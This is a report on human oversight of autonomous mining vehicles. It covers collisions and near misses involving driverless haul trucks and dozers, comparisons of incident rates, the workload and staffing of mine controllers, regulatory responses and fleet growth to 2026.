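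Even a successful switch to manual driving can leave the control system with incomplete information. In the 2018 case on the ramp, the truck did not immediately broadcast its position after a worker restarted it, and nothing in the cab warned of the delay. A second truck, using the passing lane, collided with it.

Field crews also watch the roads for the control room. The controller cannot feel a truck lose grip or see mud on a ramp, so relies on reports from the pit to decide when to slow the fleet. The crew member who reports a slippery road and the controller who slows the trucks are both part of oversight. If a mine cuts its field crew, the controller keeps the same formal authority but loses some of this information.

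Repairing trucks and calibrating their sensors, by contrast, is clearly other residual work, and automation can increase the need for it. McNab and Garcia-Vasquez cite the El Teniente copper mine in Chile, where the number of maintenance staff rose after the company introduced automated underground loaders.

Pascoe also found that workers had to find their own solutions to situations the designers had not planned for, as Bainbridge would have expected. Written job descriptions may therefore omit some of the knowledge workers use to keep the trucks moving.

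Mining companies had to choose people for these jobs and train them. At one Chilean mine, managers interviewed more than 200 employees for positions in the driverless system and transferred 80. They assessed candidates' willingness to retrain, interest in the technology and trust in autonomous systems. The 80 then trained on simulators, where they learned to recognise trouble early enough to stop the trucks. Haight and Burgess-Limerick do not report what happened to the employees who were not selected.

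Selecting people who trust automation is risky because they may be slower to question it. The mining contractor Thiess, in its guide to careers in driverless haulage, lists "Trust (but not over-reliance) in technology" as a quality it wants in pit technicians, an entry-level role in which people learn how the trucks and their haul cycle work. The job gives newcomers some of the field experience that earlier controllers had gained in conventional mines, though a technician who has never driven a haul truck will still know less about how one handles on a wet ramp.

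## Collisions and near misses at driverless mines, 2014 to 2021

Much of the public evidence on accidents with driverless haul trucks comes from Western Australia, where mines must report serious incidents and the state's safety regulator publishes short summaries of them. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues found 53 summaries about these trucks from January 2010 to May 2021. In 18 of them, a crewed vehicle entered the stretch of road reserved for a truck and the truck braked, but the two still collided in seven of those cases. In 10 others, a truck lost its grip on a wet road.

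The summaries are useful for finding causes but not for estimating how often accidents happen, because they give no driving hours and evidently leave out most minor events. Pascoe and colleagues, in the World Safety Journal (2022), counted 432 incidents involving driverless trucks at one Western Australian mine over five financial years.

### Wet roads

Water carts spray mine roads to keep dust down, but they sometimes spray too much and make the roads slippery. In February 2016, a driverless truck slid on a road that a water cart had just sprayed and stopped about four metres outside its lane. After another truck slid in July 2017, investigators initially blamed an overwatered ramp, and engineers found that the truck had worked as designed. In May 2018, a truck turned sideways on a wet ramp, reached dry ground while still sliding and rolled over. Two more trucks hit other driverless trucks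 after rain, one in March 2019 and the other in February 2020. These accidents put nobody at risk, but Burgess-Limerick and colleagues warn that a slide near a crewed vehicle could be much more serious.

The state's current traffic code for mines, the Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety's *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026), includes a formula that shows how quickly the danger grows. Leaving out reaction time, the distance a truck needs to stop, in metres, is

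V² / (254 × (d + 0.01g))

where V is the speed in km/h, d is the grip of the road surface and g is the slope in percent, negative when the truck is going downhill. The truck in July 2017 was travelling at 47 km/h down a seven-degree ramp, a slope of about −12%. On a good dry surface, where the code sets d at 0.47, it would have needed about 25 metres to stop. If water had halved the grip, it would have needed about 78 metres.

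In the early period at the mine that Pascoe and colleagues studied, the lower speed limits that people set on wet roads could cause trucks to leave their lanes, because a truck that reached a 20 km/h zone braked immediately from 60 km/h. Sudden stops after network failures had a similar effect.

### Vehicles that crossed a truck's path

Several drivers of crewed vehicles checked the screen for trucks' permission lines and still ended up in danger. In January 2015, the driver of a light vehicle approaching an intersection saw a truck's lights but could not find its permission line. While the driver was zooming out to look for it, both vehicles entered the intersection, and they stopped five to ten metres apart. On a night shift in June 2019, a lighting tower was shining into a water cart's windscreen. The driver used the map to look for trucks, misread where one was, and stopped three metres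 from it.

In March 2016, the driver of another water cart saw an approaching truck on the screen and wrongly judged that there was enough room to turn. The truck's sensors had a poor view of the cart from that side. The truck braked when it detected the cart, but its wheels locked and the two collided.

Incidents also happened around excavators, where bulldozers and graders keep the ground clean. The trucks' lanes can switch from one side of the excavator to the other, and a new lane running through the area being cleared could surprise operators who were not watching the display. Pascoe and colleagues linked 66 incidents involving driverless trucks to these clean-up machines, and three involving crewed trucks.

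Burgess-Limerick and colleagues attribute most of these events to a loss of situation awareness, meaning the driver did not know what the truck was about to do. They suggest over-trust as the main cause of only one, a near miss in January 2018 in which a light-vehicle driver apparently counted on a truck to stop. A clearer screen would help a driver who does not know where the truck is going, but not one who knows and expects it to give way. A mine can find drivers who over-trust the trucks by checking replays.

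### A turning loop that existed only in the software

On a night shift in August 2014, a controller sent a driverless truck to an excavator on the floor of a pit. To get under the excavator's bucket, the truck had to turn right at an intersection and drive around a loop. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, the control system contained the intersection and the loop, but nobody had marked the intersection on the ground or told drivers what it was for.

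A water cart was coming the other way. Its driver did not know the truck would turn and realised too late, but tried to get clear. The truck detected the water cart in its path but could not avoid it. The truck was travelling at about 40 km/h, or 11 metres a second. By the formula in the 2026 code, it would have needed at least 13 metres to stop on a good flat road once its brakes took hold. The collision badly damaged the truck and left the driver with minor injuries.

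The mistake was releasing the loop for use before anyone had made it visible in the pit. The regulator's account doesn't suggest that any part of the truck or control system broke. The regulator called the mine's process for planning and assigning roads inadequate. It also listed the driver's incomplete awareness of the truck's path as a contributory cause, since the water cart had a screen for following it. But the mine had given the driver no other warning. If there had been a sign at the intersection, a driver who missed the permission line might still have expected the truck to turn.

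Other incidents also began with a map that didn't match the site. In May 2018, someone entered the wrong boundary for a driverless drill. The drill crossed a line of cones while moving to a new position and entered an area where a crewed drill was working. Workers nearby saw this and called the control room, where an operator stopped the driverless drill about 15 metres from the crewed one. Drills move slowly, which left time to react, but the operator learned of the problem only because workers were close enough to see it.

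People could also make matters worse by trusting the map too much, even when the truck had detected an obstacle. At the mine that Pascoe and colleagues studied, surveyors had not added some windrows, or banks of earth, to the virtual map. A truck reversing to dump would detect the bank and stop, but the technician's display could show nothing in the way. If the technician overrode the detection, the truck continued towards its dump point and reversed over the bank. The mistake is understandable, because clearing detected objects was part of the technicians' job, the sensors could not tell tumbleweed from a solid obstacle, and some stops were false alarms.

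### Recovering stopped trucks

Three of the best-documented incidents happened after a truck had made a safe stop.

In the October 2018 collision on a ramp, a worker drove a restarted truck into the passing lane before the truck began broadcasting its position. The driverless truck approaching from behind therefore received no warning and could not stop in time, and the worker could not see it coming. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues conclude that every component worked as intended. Keeping the passing lane closed until the restarted truck appeared on the map would probably have prevented the collision.

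The cause of the February 2019 collision is less clear. A truck was reversing at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine when it lost its wireless connection and stopped. When the connection returned, the truck's lidar detected a parked truck behind it, and it stayed where it was. Then it reversed into the parked truck. Fortescue's chief executive said the collision "was not the result of any failure of the autonomous system". Burgess-Limerick and colleagues disagree, and think some kind of communication error occurred between the truck and the control room. They do not explain why the truck moved after detecting the obstacle, so it is unclear whether software or a person released it. Nobody was behind the truck, but an occupied light vehicle could have been there.

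The near miss of December 2019 also began with a network problem. A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and two driverless trucks stopped. According to *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) from DMIRS, the department that then regulated the state's mines, staff believed that the trucks had lost their connection and could not resume driverless operation. In fact, both were still connected. The control system was holding them back with a safety boundary because other vehicles nearby had lost their connections.

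Two workers went to drive the trucks away manually. Meanwhile, following instructions, staff were deactivating the vehicles that had lost contact. Deactivating the last one removed its safety boundary, the only thing keeping the trucks stopped. Both trucks resumed their last command, sounded their horns twice and moved forward. One worker got into the cab and took control. The other, who was about to board, stepped aside as the truck drove past.

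This was a mode error. The trucks were in exception mode, so they could start again by themselves once the system cleared them. The workers should have approached them only after someone had suspended them. Lights on the trucks showed their mode, but the workers did not notice. DMIRS suggests that earlier network problems may have made the workers less sensitive to the danger. They had probably seen many trucks stop because they had no connection and stay stopped.

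Burgess-Limerick and colleagues include this near miss among events in which all systems worked as designed. The trucks did, but the network did not, because the trailer had failed first. The collisions of August 2014 and October 2018 are better examples of accidents without a component failure. In both, the machines followed their rules, and the people involved lacked information they needed.

In a simpler mode error in June 2014, a worker riding in a truck to calibrate it apparently switched it to manual by accident, and 15 seconds later it drove up a windrow. Nobody was hurt, but the mine suspended its driverless fleet. Better training might reduce such mistakes, but a guarded switch or an unmistakable warning would help even when a trained person is distracted.

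The usual methods of looking for risks in mines ask what would happen if a given part failed, so they can miss accidents in which no part fails. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues recommend adding methods such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which examines whether the people and software controlling a process have the information they need to act safely. An analyst using it for the October 2018 recovery could have asked how the worker would know whether the other trucks could detect the restarted one.

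### Whether driverless trucks had fewer incidents

The most detailed comparison is by Pascoe and colleagues, who studied a mine as it changed from crewed to driverless trucks in financial years 2014 to 2018. Of the 1,223 incident reports they reviewed, 998 involved haul trucks. Crewed trucks had 968 incidents per million hours driven and driverless trucks had 866, about 11% fewer.

Other figures suggest a much larger improvement. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that the incident rate at BHP's Jimblebar mine fell by more than 90% over the four years in which the mine introduced driverless trucks. They also cite a 2023 presentation in which Rio Tinto reported a roughly tenfold difference in collision near misses between its crewed and driverless sites. They took the Jimblebar figure from the study by Pascoe and colleagues, so the 11% difference and the 90% fall come from the same set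 of incidents.

The larger figure is the change in the rate for the whole site, crewed and driverless trucks together, between the first year and the last. The smaller one compares the two kinds of truck over the full period. If each kind had kept its average rate throughout, replacing every crewed truck would have reduced the site's rate by only 11%. Something else must have changed, perhaps the software, the roads or the way people reported incidents.

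The site's rate was 589 incidents per million hours in 2014, 858 in 2015, 724 in 2016 and 540 in 2017. It then dropped to 51 in 2018, so nearly all of the fall happened in one year. Pascoe and colleagues give an average of 921 for the whole period, but an average cannot be higher than every yearly rate, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Until someone corrects them, the 90% fall is poor evidence for the benefits of driverless trucks.

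The mine recorded different things for the two kinds of truck, which creates a separate problem when comparing them. The table converts some of the study's counts into rates, using the hours implied by the study's totals. Some rows overlap because the study sorted each incident both by type and by hazard.

| Incidents per million hours driven | Crewed trucks | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded incidents | 968 | 866 |
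| Injuries to drivers or technicians | 233 | 6 |
| Haul truck failed to give way to another | 127 | 0 |
| Linked to road conditions | 55 | 233 |
| Linked to clean-up machines | 5 | 132 |
| Truck left its lane | No such category | 381 |
| System detected a possible collision | No such category | 271 |

Three quarters of the driverless incidents were trucks leaving their lanes or detecting a possible collision. A crewed truck that drifted out of its lane and back would probably have left no record unless the driver reported it. Without those two categories, the driverless rate would be about 214 incidents per million hours, or 78% below the crewed rate. That figure overstates the benefit, because many of the trucks that left their lanes really were sliding. Still, the apparent benefit ranges from 11% to 78% depending on which incidents are counted.

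Pascoe and colleagues first searched the company's database for health and safety incidents and could not find some truck accidents they knew about. The company had filed a significant share of the driverless incidents as "financial" rather than "safety", so a count based only on safety reports would have made driverless trucks look safer than they were. The researchers also warn that staff may not have reported every incident and that another analyst might have sorted the reports differently.

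The strongest evidence in favour of driverless trucks is the fall in injuries. The study recorded 136 injuries to people driving crewed trucks and three to technicians working on driverless ones. After adjusting for hours driven, the injury rate was nearly forty times as high for crewed trucks. Many drivers had hurt their backs, necks or shoulders from hours of sitting, rough roads and the jolt of heavy loads landing in the tray. Removing the driver from the cab prevents these injuries regardless of how well the software drives.

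The injury figures are weaker evidence about the safety of people outside the truck, such as dozer operators and water-cart drivers. Incidents linked to clean-up machines and road conditions were more common with driverless trucks, though better recording may explain some of the increase. Deaths at a single mine are too rare to show whether these people are safer. All of Western Australia had five fatal haul-truck accidents between 2000 and 2012.

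Rio Tinto's figures are more relevant to people in other vehicles because they cover near misses between vehicles. But Rio Tinto compared different sites, which may also differ in their roads, traffic and reporting habits. Driverless trucks probably reduced collisions, since they no longer failed to give way to one another, but it is uncertain by how much.

### What changed in the rules and the equipment

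Work on the 2015 code of practice started before the water-cart collision, so the code did not begin as a response to it. Engineering News' *WA introduces world's first code of practice for autonomous mining* reported that the code, released in September 2015, had been 18 months in the making. Comments on the draft closed on 22 August, six days after the collision, according to *Public comment sought on safety of autonomous mining in WA*, a notice on Mining.com.

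The collision may still have influenced the final text. The risks that the Department of Mines and Petroleum listed in the code include failing to turn a virtual intersection into an actual one on the ground, which is what happened in August 2014. They also include accidentally switching a machine between modes, as the worker calibrating a truck had done that June, and checking on a driverless machine that has failed, which is how the boarding near miss began more than four years later. That mine therefore had a general warning, but not one about trucks that only appeared to have failed.

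Pascoe and colleagues report that after the water-cart collision, driverless trucks in Western Australia were also changed so that they could predict when a crewed vehicle was heading for their route and slow down before it arrived. This may have helped more than a new rule would have, because it works even if the crewed vehicle's driver has not looked at the screen.

The code also explained which events mines had to report under the state's mining law. Mines had to report a truck that started moving without clearance or failed to stop on command. Near misses with an oncoming vehicle were only "potentially reportable", and mines did not have to report a truck that failed to start when told to. These rules make sense for a regulator concerned with injuries, but they leave the state's incident data unable to show how often trucks stopped and needed help, which is the figure needed to judge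 whether a mine has enough people overseeing its trucks.

The boarding near miss led DMIRS to issue more specific advice, though 17 months later. It told mines to define when a truck is safe to approach, base their boarding procedures on the manufacturer's recommendations, and observe workers carrying them out. Mines were to assess the risks before letting people override a safety control. DMIRS also called for robust communication networks. A backup for the failed trailer might have made the recovery unnecessary, whereas the other measures depend on workers doing the right thing beside a truck that could move.

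It is unclear whether the collisions of October 2018 and February 2019 changed any rules. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues had only the regulator's short summary of each, plus a news report on the second. The regulator had published fuller accounts of the water-cart collision and the boarding near miss, with lists of causes. The October 2018 collision arguably warranted a fuller account too, since a worker was in the cab and other mines could have checked for the startup delay that caused it.

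International guidance developed alongside Western Australia's rules. In September 2014, the group writing the state's code held a workshop with the International Organization for Standardization committee drafting a safety standard for autonomous earth-moving machines. A 2019 version of that standard also covers mining. The Global Mining Guidelines Group, an industry body, published a guideline that year, and the New South Wales regulator published one in 2020.

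Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think that all of these documents pay too little attention to how people and machines work together. They want mines to require anyone selling a driverless system to provide a plan for matters such as staffing, training and display design. They also say that mines have to put considerable effort into testing each software update before installing it, partly because manufacturers tell them little about what has changed. A worker who has learned how a truck behaves in each mode needs to know when an update changes that.

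Western Australia does not appear to have revised the 2015 code. The Department of Mines and Petroleum wrote it under a 1994 mining safety law, and the regulator still describes it that way on a web page last updated in February 2025. The state has since moved to a general work safety law passed in 2020. In 2026 the regulator issued its new traffic code for mines under that law. The new code has a short section on driverless machines, which refers readers to the 2015 code for details.

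One section of the newer code reflects some of the accidents. In it, the Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety asks companies planning to introduce driverless machines to consider overwatered roads, emergency braking and loss of control. The 2015 code mentioned only sliding and skidding. The department also asks companies to plan how people will reach and recover the machines. Elsewhere in the code, it advises water-cart drivers to spray roads in patches and avoid soaking slopes and junctions. Courts may treat an approved code as evidence of what people know about a hazard, so a mine operator would now find it harder to argue that a slide on an overwatered ramp was unforeseeable.

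The 2015 code, the state's main code on driverless mining, does not apply to remote operations centres. Mines usually put their first control rooms on site, but Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that companies are increasingly moving controllers to remote centres, where it is harder to know what is happening in the pit. The controller who has to slow the trucks when a road gets wet may work in one of these centres.

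## The workload of mine controllers, 2015 to 2024

The controller who slows the trucks when a road gets wet may also be answering the radio, redirecting a truck and writing a report. When Peta Chirgwin began a six-year study of Australian control rooms in the mid-2010s, there was little research on how much of this work one person could do. *Skills development and training of future workers in mining automation control rooms* (Chirgwin, 2021) reported that automation had increased controllers' workload and that companies had given the job little thought.

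### Inside seven control rooms

Chirgwin observed seven control rooms at four companies that mined coal or iron ore. Some rooms ran crewed trucks and others driverless ones, and some were at the mine while others were in a city. She interviewed more than 100 people informally, including controllers, managers, suppliers and educators, mostly one at a time while they worked.

She had also been a technician and project controller for a manufacturer installing its first driverless truck system in Australia. Six years later she returned to the same operation and worked as a controller for five months. The control rooms had looked orderly from the outside, but she wrote that true observation began only once she was in the role.

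Chirgwin disclosed that she was employed at the control rooms she had observed. An insider notices things that people hide from visitors, such as missed toilet breaks, but may also share her colleagues' grievances. She published no counts of exceptions or the time each one took, and confidentiality prevents others from checking her data. She returned to only one control room, so her account of how the work changed relies on that site and on the memories of controllers who had run both kinds of truck. She also helped write a national qualification for controllers, which gave her an interest in showing that they lacked training. But she found the same shortages of staff and training in all seven rooms, so one bad employer is unlikely to explain them.

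### Automation made the job busier

Several controllers who had worked with both crewed and driverless trucks told Chirgwin that they had expected automation to make their work easier. Instead, they had more to do, more to think about and more people to talk to. In driverless operations, the controller had to act every few minutes, often while doing something else. Some controllers ran crewed and driverless trucks at the same time, although the two involved different work.

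This happened even though control rooms gained staff. Driverless operations had more technical support, and at the site Chirgwin knew best, the company moved some of the controller's tasks to a builder as the fleet grew. The extra staff did not fully make up for the decisions drivers no longer made.

Companies also gave controllers work that had little to do with the trucks. All the controllers Chirgwin interviewed had to write reports on what happened during their shift and justify what they had done, although the software already recorded much of it. Many saw the reports as a way to save someone else time. Companies often made controllers responsible for new systems that tracked tyres, fuel, weather and creek levels too, usually without asking them first. This residual work, which is separate from oversight, takes up the time of the person responsible for oversight.

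Chirgwin listed 232 tasks involved in running a fleet. The controller was responsible for 52 of them, three times as many as any other role. She left out tasks unrelated to the fleet, which many controllers also had. The number of tasks is only a rough guide to workload, since some come up every few minutes and others perhaps once a shift.

It was fairly common for controllers to work up to six hours of a 12-hour shift without a break, even to use the toilet, and some worked all 12 hours without one. Several fell asleep at their desks, although they had sleep pods. Often nobody was available to relieve them, but some stayed at their desks when a colleague suggested a rest. Chirgwin thought many were overachievers who rarely complained, which made it easier for companies to leave the job as it was.

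Of 50 controllers Chirgwin interviewed, 38 reported health problems such as migraines, lost sleep and urinary tract infections. She did not claim that the work had caused these problems, and she had no comparison group. Most controllers said they liked the job.

*Haul Truck Automation* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, World Safety Journal, 2022) also describes long periods of inactivity followed by demanding problems. A supervisor may face a network outage, a sliding truck and a broken-down machine at once. Supervisors rarely know the trucks' operating limits, yet they are blamed for accidents in which a truck did what its programmers intended. For example, a truck may take the longest route to the crusher because the system has detected repeated stoppages on the direct one. This can look like a fault, and supervisors seldom have time to find the reason.

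### How many trucks one controller can run

A controller interviewed for Pascoe's doctoral thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), said that one controller looked after 25 trucks on average, with one builder. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote the same controller describing the work as "constant just churn; it doesn't stop; it's relentless".

The figure is one person's estimate, and other evidence is hard to compare with it. Chirgwin (2022), in *The Future of Skills in Mining Automation Control Rooms*, studied ten controllers who ran a fleet of 100 driverless trucks. Each controller had ten trucks if all ten worked at once, or about 40 if they were spread evenly over four crews.

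Whether 25 trucks is too many depends on how often they need help and for how long. The share of time a controller spends on exceptions is

machines × exceptions per machine-hour × hours per exception

Suppose each of 25 trucks has an exception that needs the controller's help once every two hours, and each exception takes three minutes (0.05 hours) to handle. The controller is then busy 62.5% of the time (25 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.625). Some trucks still have to wait, because exceptions arrive at irregular intervals and some come while the controller is dealing with an earlier one.

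A simple queue gives an estimate of the wait. It assumes that exceptions arrive at random, that the time needed for each varies around the average, and that one person handles them in turn. The average wait before the controller starts on an exception is then

time per exception × share busy / (1 − share busy)

With 25 trucks, the average wait is 3 × 0.625 / 0.375 = 5 minutes. With 35 trucks, the controller is busy 87.5% of the time and the average wait is 21 minutes. A 40% increase in the number of trucks therefore more than quadruples the wait.

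This formula overstates the wait because a stopped truck cannot raise another exception, so new exceptions become less frequent as more trucks queue for help. The last column of the table allows for this by counting exceptions only while trucks are running.

| Trucks | Share of time busy, simple queue | Average wait, simple queue | Average wait, allowing for stopped trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 62.5% | 5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
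| 35 | 87.5% | 21 minutes | 8.3 minutes |

The corrected wait still more than doubles. A mine could avoid the increase by making exceptions quicker to resolve. If a better display cut the time per exception from three minutes to two, a controller with 35 trucks would be busy about 58% of the time, less than the controller with 25 trucks in the original example.

The same arithmetic may explain some of the missed breaks. A controller covering for a colleague oversees 50 trucks, which create 75 minutes of work every hour, so trucks start to queue for attention within minutes. Chirgwin found that when a colleague or supervisor did take over, controllers generally came back before their break was finished.

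Other duties reduce the controller's spare time further. If reports and routine radio calls took 12 minutes an hour, the controller with 25 trucks would have about ten minutes left to look at the fleet as a whole.

A single fault that stops many trucks at once is much worse than a busy hour. If a network failure stops all 25 trucks and each needs three minutes of the controller's attention, clearing them takes 75 minutes, and the last truck waits 72 minutes before anyone starts on it. The total would be shorter if some trucks restarted by themselves when the connection returned, but any truck that a field worker has to drive away could take far longer than three minutes.

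These examples use invented rates because mines have not published real ones. A mine could collect them fairly easily. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (Schrank, Walocha and colleagues, 2023) measured how long an operator took to accept each request from a driverless road vehicle, and how long the operator then took to resolve it. The time to accept shows whether requests are waiting, and the time to resolve provides the hours per exception in the formula.

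The study's 34 participants resolved simulated requests quickly even while doing a memory task meant to imitate other demands on an operator. This suggests some extra mental load need not slow people down. But the participants were engineers aged 23 to 31 in a laboratory, so the result is weak evidence about a controller in the tenth hour of a shift.

### Why mines had too few controllers

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe a vicious cycle. Mines had too few controllers, so the ones they had were overworked. Some burned out and left, leaving more work for the rest. The shortage also made it hard to release anyone for training, which added to the stress and made the job less satisfying. Chirgwin's observations support most of this account. She saw people leave the job over health and other problems they had never reported, though she did not measure how many left or compare their reasons.

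Burgess-Limerick and colleagues blame the rapid expansion of driverless haulage. The number of driverless trucks worldwide grew by 39% in a year to reach 1,070 in 2022, and 706 of them were in Australia. At that rate, the number would double in just over two years. It takes time to train people in both mining and the control system, and every new driverless mine needed people with experience of both.

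Growth is only part of the explanation, because the number of people needed was small. At 25 trucks per controller, Australia's 706 trucks would have required about 28 controllers at any moment. Staffing one position around the clock in 12-hour shifts takes about four people, so the country would have needed a little over 100, plus cover for leave and training. The true number was probably higher because small fleets cannot share a controller. But companies order trucks well before they arrive, and could have started training a few extra people when they ordered the trucks.

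Chirgwin cites a 2017 business case for driverless haulage that described control room operators as a key component. It listed the costs of managing the change and writing documentation, but not the cost of training the controllers. Experienced controllers of crewed fleets often waited two or three months for training from the manufacturer. Most other training came from colleagues, who passed on what they had worked out for themselves.

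In 2018, a group of mining companies, suppliers and colleges met in Western Australia to develop training for driverless mines. Chirgwin, a member, recalled that many expected to adapt an existing course for controllers, not realising that controllers had largely trained themselves. The first nationally recognised qualification followed in 2020, twelve years after driverless trucks entered commercial service.

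The evidence for cost-cutting is weaker. Companies saved money on drivers but added people to the control room, which they would be unlikely to do if they wanted to save on supervision. Some decisions did put production ahead of oversight, though. Companies often refused to let controllers attend training because they did not want to lose production while the controllers were away, which saved money in the short term but kept the cycle going.

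Fast growth therefore probably caused the shortage, and poor planning made it last. It is harder to say whether oversight weakened. Controllers had less time for each decision than with crewed trucks, but they were doing a different job. Settling the question would take figures from one driverless mine over several years, and nobody has published them.

When the Northparkes underground mine in Australia introduced loaders that drive themselves between the loading and dumping points, it let its crews decide how many each operator should run, according to Burgess-Limerick and colleagues. One person could control four, but the crews found this too tiring and settled on three. Operators also listed problems and improvements they wanted, and designers acted on many of them, including by removing fault alarms that were useful only to engineers. Operators had become so used to acknowledging these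 alarms that at least one had failed to react to a critical error. Letting crews set the ratio was better than basing it on how many machines the software could connect to one desk, though it worked partly because managers were willing to accept the crews' decision.

### Moving controllers to distant cities

During the six years of Chirgwin's study, the company where she worked as a controller moved its control room from the mine to a city. Such a move could ease the staffing problem, because several mines can share one centre. If two controllers share 50 trucks and whoever is free takes the next exception, the average wait falls from five minutes to about two, under the simple assumptions used above. Some crews at Northparkes worked this way, with any of three operators able to control any loader.

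Chirgwin saw little sign that companies had gained this advantage. Controllers at the city centres seemed to get better breaks, but most crews were still understaffed. The companies had set up the rooms much as they had at the mines, with similar roles and hours. Controllers who had lived a few minutes from the control room while on shift now travelled more than half an hour each way. Most had to drive home after 12 hours of work because public transport did not fit their shifts. She concluded that the move had brought controllers little benefit and might have harmed their health.

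Sharing trucks also works only if each controller knows more than one pit, which is harder from a distance. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that remote supervisors of underground loaders, who could not feel how rough a road was, sometimes let the machines go so fast that they needed more unplanned maintenance. Some mines keep the loader control room underground so that controllers can talk more easily to the people working there.

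Distance also affects the people in the pit. A field worker calling by radio cannot tell that the controller is on the telephone or already dealing with someone else's request, and may mistake a slow answer for indifference. Good relations help both sides cope with such misunderstandings, but they are harder to build between people who seldom meet, especially if the controller has never worked in a pit. These relations matter for safety because controllers depend on field workers to report slippery roads.

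Chirgwin wrote that the move also appeared to have removed some of the controllers' decision rights, but did not specify which. Having to ask before slowing or stopping trucks would have weakened their oversight, while losing only a say in the production schedule may have made little difference to safety.

### A trainee with three dozers

At Wilpinjong, a coal mine in New South Wales, the operators of semi-autonomous dozers worked from a caravan and could talk face to face with the people around the machines. A dozer still hit a crewed excavator there on 27 May 2019. The regulator's investigation describes in unusual detail what a supervisor can miss while attending to another machine.

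The dozers pushed rock and soil along parallel strips called slots, then reversed for the next push. An operator drove the first push in each slot by remote control, and the dozer could then repeat it alone. After 12 passes without intervention, it had to stop for the operator. This rule limited how long a dozer could go without attention but could not ensure that anyone was watching a particular pass.

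The mine started with one semi-autonomous dozer in 2015, had three by 2017 and added a fourth in 2018. According to the NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019), the mine's risk assessment did not cover whether more dozers, moving more often, required extra protection. On the day of the collision, one dozer was under maintenance and a trainee was running the other three under instruction from an experienced operator.

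An excavator was clearing the ground behind the slots. After a meal break, its driver discussed the afternoon's work with the trainee and the instructor, but they did not go over each dozer's location. The driver thought all three dozers were at the southern end. One was still working in slot 16, further north, and piled-up material hid it from the driver.

Shortly before 1.40 pm, the dozer operator was watching one of the southern dozers when the other stopped and needed help. The operator switched to it and began looking for the fault. Meanwhile, the excavator moved past the end of a bank of earth that should have separated it from slot 16, and the third dozer reversed towards the excavator at about 7 km/h.

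The dozer pushed the excavator about 1.5 metres sideways and kept driving towards its programmed position, hitting the excavator several times. It did not stop until about 14 seconds after the first contact, when the control system detected that the dozer's tracks had been slipping for five seconds. The excavator driver was unhurt but could not climb down safely because the ladder was damaged.

The driver tried to radio the dozer operator during the collision but could not get through. The NSW Resources Regulator's earlier release, *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and manned excavator* (2019), adds that the driver had no other way to stop the dozer. In the driverless truck operations that Pascoe and colleagues describe in the World Safety Journal, equipment operators carried a device that could stop every truck within several hundred metres.

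The selected dozer's four cameras filled the operator's main display, while the other dozers, including the one in slot 16, appeared as small pictures at the side. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues consider it entirely understandable that someone looking for a fault on one dozer did not notice what was happening to another. An instructor in the same room did not prevent the collision either. A separate camera overlooking the whole area might have helped, but nobody had reset it, and it shared a screen with another system.

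This shows a gap in the staffing formula. The dozer in slot 16 raised no exception before the collision because its control system had no sign of a problem. The excavator lacked the equipment that would have made it visible to the dozers, and a damaged sensor had disabled a second positioning system. Only a person could have recognised the danger, and the operator was busy with a real exception elsewhere. While an operator handles an exception, nobody may be watching the other machines. A staffing ratio that keeps waits short can therefore still leave those machines unwatched for much of the shift.

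Giving each operator fewer dozers would have reduced this risk but not removed it, because an operator with only two machines still stops watching one while fixing the other. Before the collision, the mine's risk assessment had considered a more reliable safeguard, collision avoidance equipment for crewed machines, but the mine had decided that this was not reasonably practicable. The regulator does not say whether cost was the reason. Its preliminary investigation found no material breach of safety law, but it advised mines to ask "why not?" when considering an extra safeguard.

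By October 2019, the mine had fitted the excavator with a system that tracked it and the dozers, gave a warning when a dozer came within 25 metres of the excavator, and stopped the dozer at 20 metres. A dozer reversing at 7 km/h covers those five metres in less than three seconds, so the protection depends on the automatic stop rather than on an operator noticing the warning. The mine also required everyone entering the area to carry a device that could stop all dozers within 400 metres, and gave the area camera its own screen. The regulator's list of changes does not include reducing the maximum number of dozers one person may run.

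## Driverless mines at larger scale, 2022 to 2026

In 2022, by one count, the world had about 1,070 driverless haul trucks, two thirds of them in Australia. By 2026 most driverless haul trucks were in China, where a single mine could run several hundred. Companies publish fleet sizes much more readily than the number of people overseeing the trucks, so changes in supervision are harder to track than fleet growth.

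### Where the trucks are

GlobalData, a market research company, tracks driverless trucks at surface mines. Mining Technology published GlobalData's totals for July 2024 and July 2025, and *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (GlobalData, 2026) gives the total for July 2026.

| Driverless haul trucks | July 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 562 | 2,090 | 3,843 |
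| Rest of the world | 1,518 | 1,742 | 1,841 |
| Total | 2,080 | 3,832 | 5,684 |

Outside China, the number of trucks grew by 15% in the first year and 6% in the second. Australia's total rose from 927 in July 2024 to 1,024 in July 2025, when Canada had 344 and Chile had 208. Mining Technology expected the world total to reach nearly 5,000 by the end of 2030, but the total passed that figure within a year.

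GlobalData's count includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, so some may still have had a person at the wheel. It also seems to have missed many Chinese trucks in 2024. Yang (2025), in *矿山无人驾驶渐成“新常态”*, reported about 2,500 driverless trucks in China's open-pit coal mines in 2024, up more than 120% on 2023. That implies roughly 1,100 in 2023, about twice the number GlobalData found there in July 2024. So some of the 84% rise in GlobalData's world total a year later probably came from trucks it had missed earlier.

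Chinese forecasts for the number of driverless mining trucks have been too high. Yang reported that more than 5,000 were expected in 2025, but just over 4,000 were running at the end of that year, according to China Energy News (2026). Wang Danshi of the China National Coal Association traces the growth from 88 trucks in 2020, according to LINE TODAY. Zhang (2026) reported that Wang expects more than 10,000 by 2026 or 2027.

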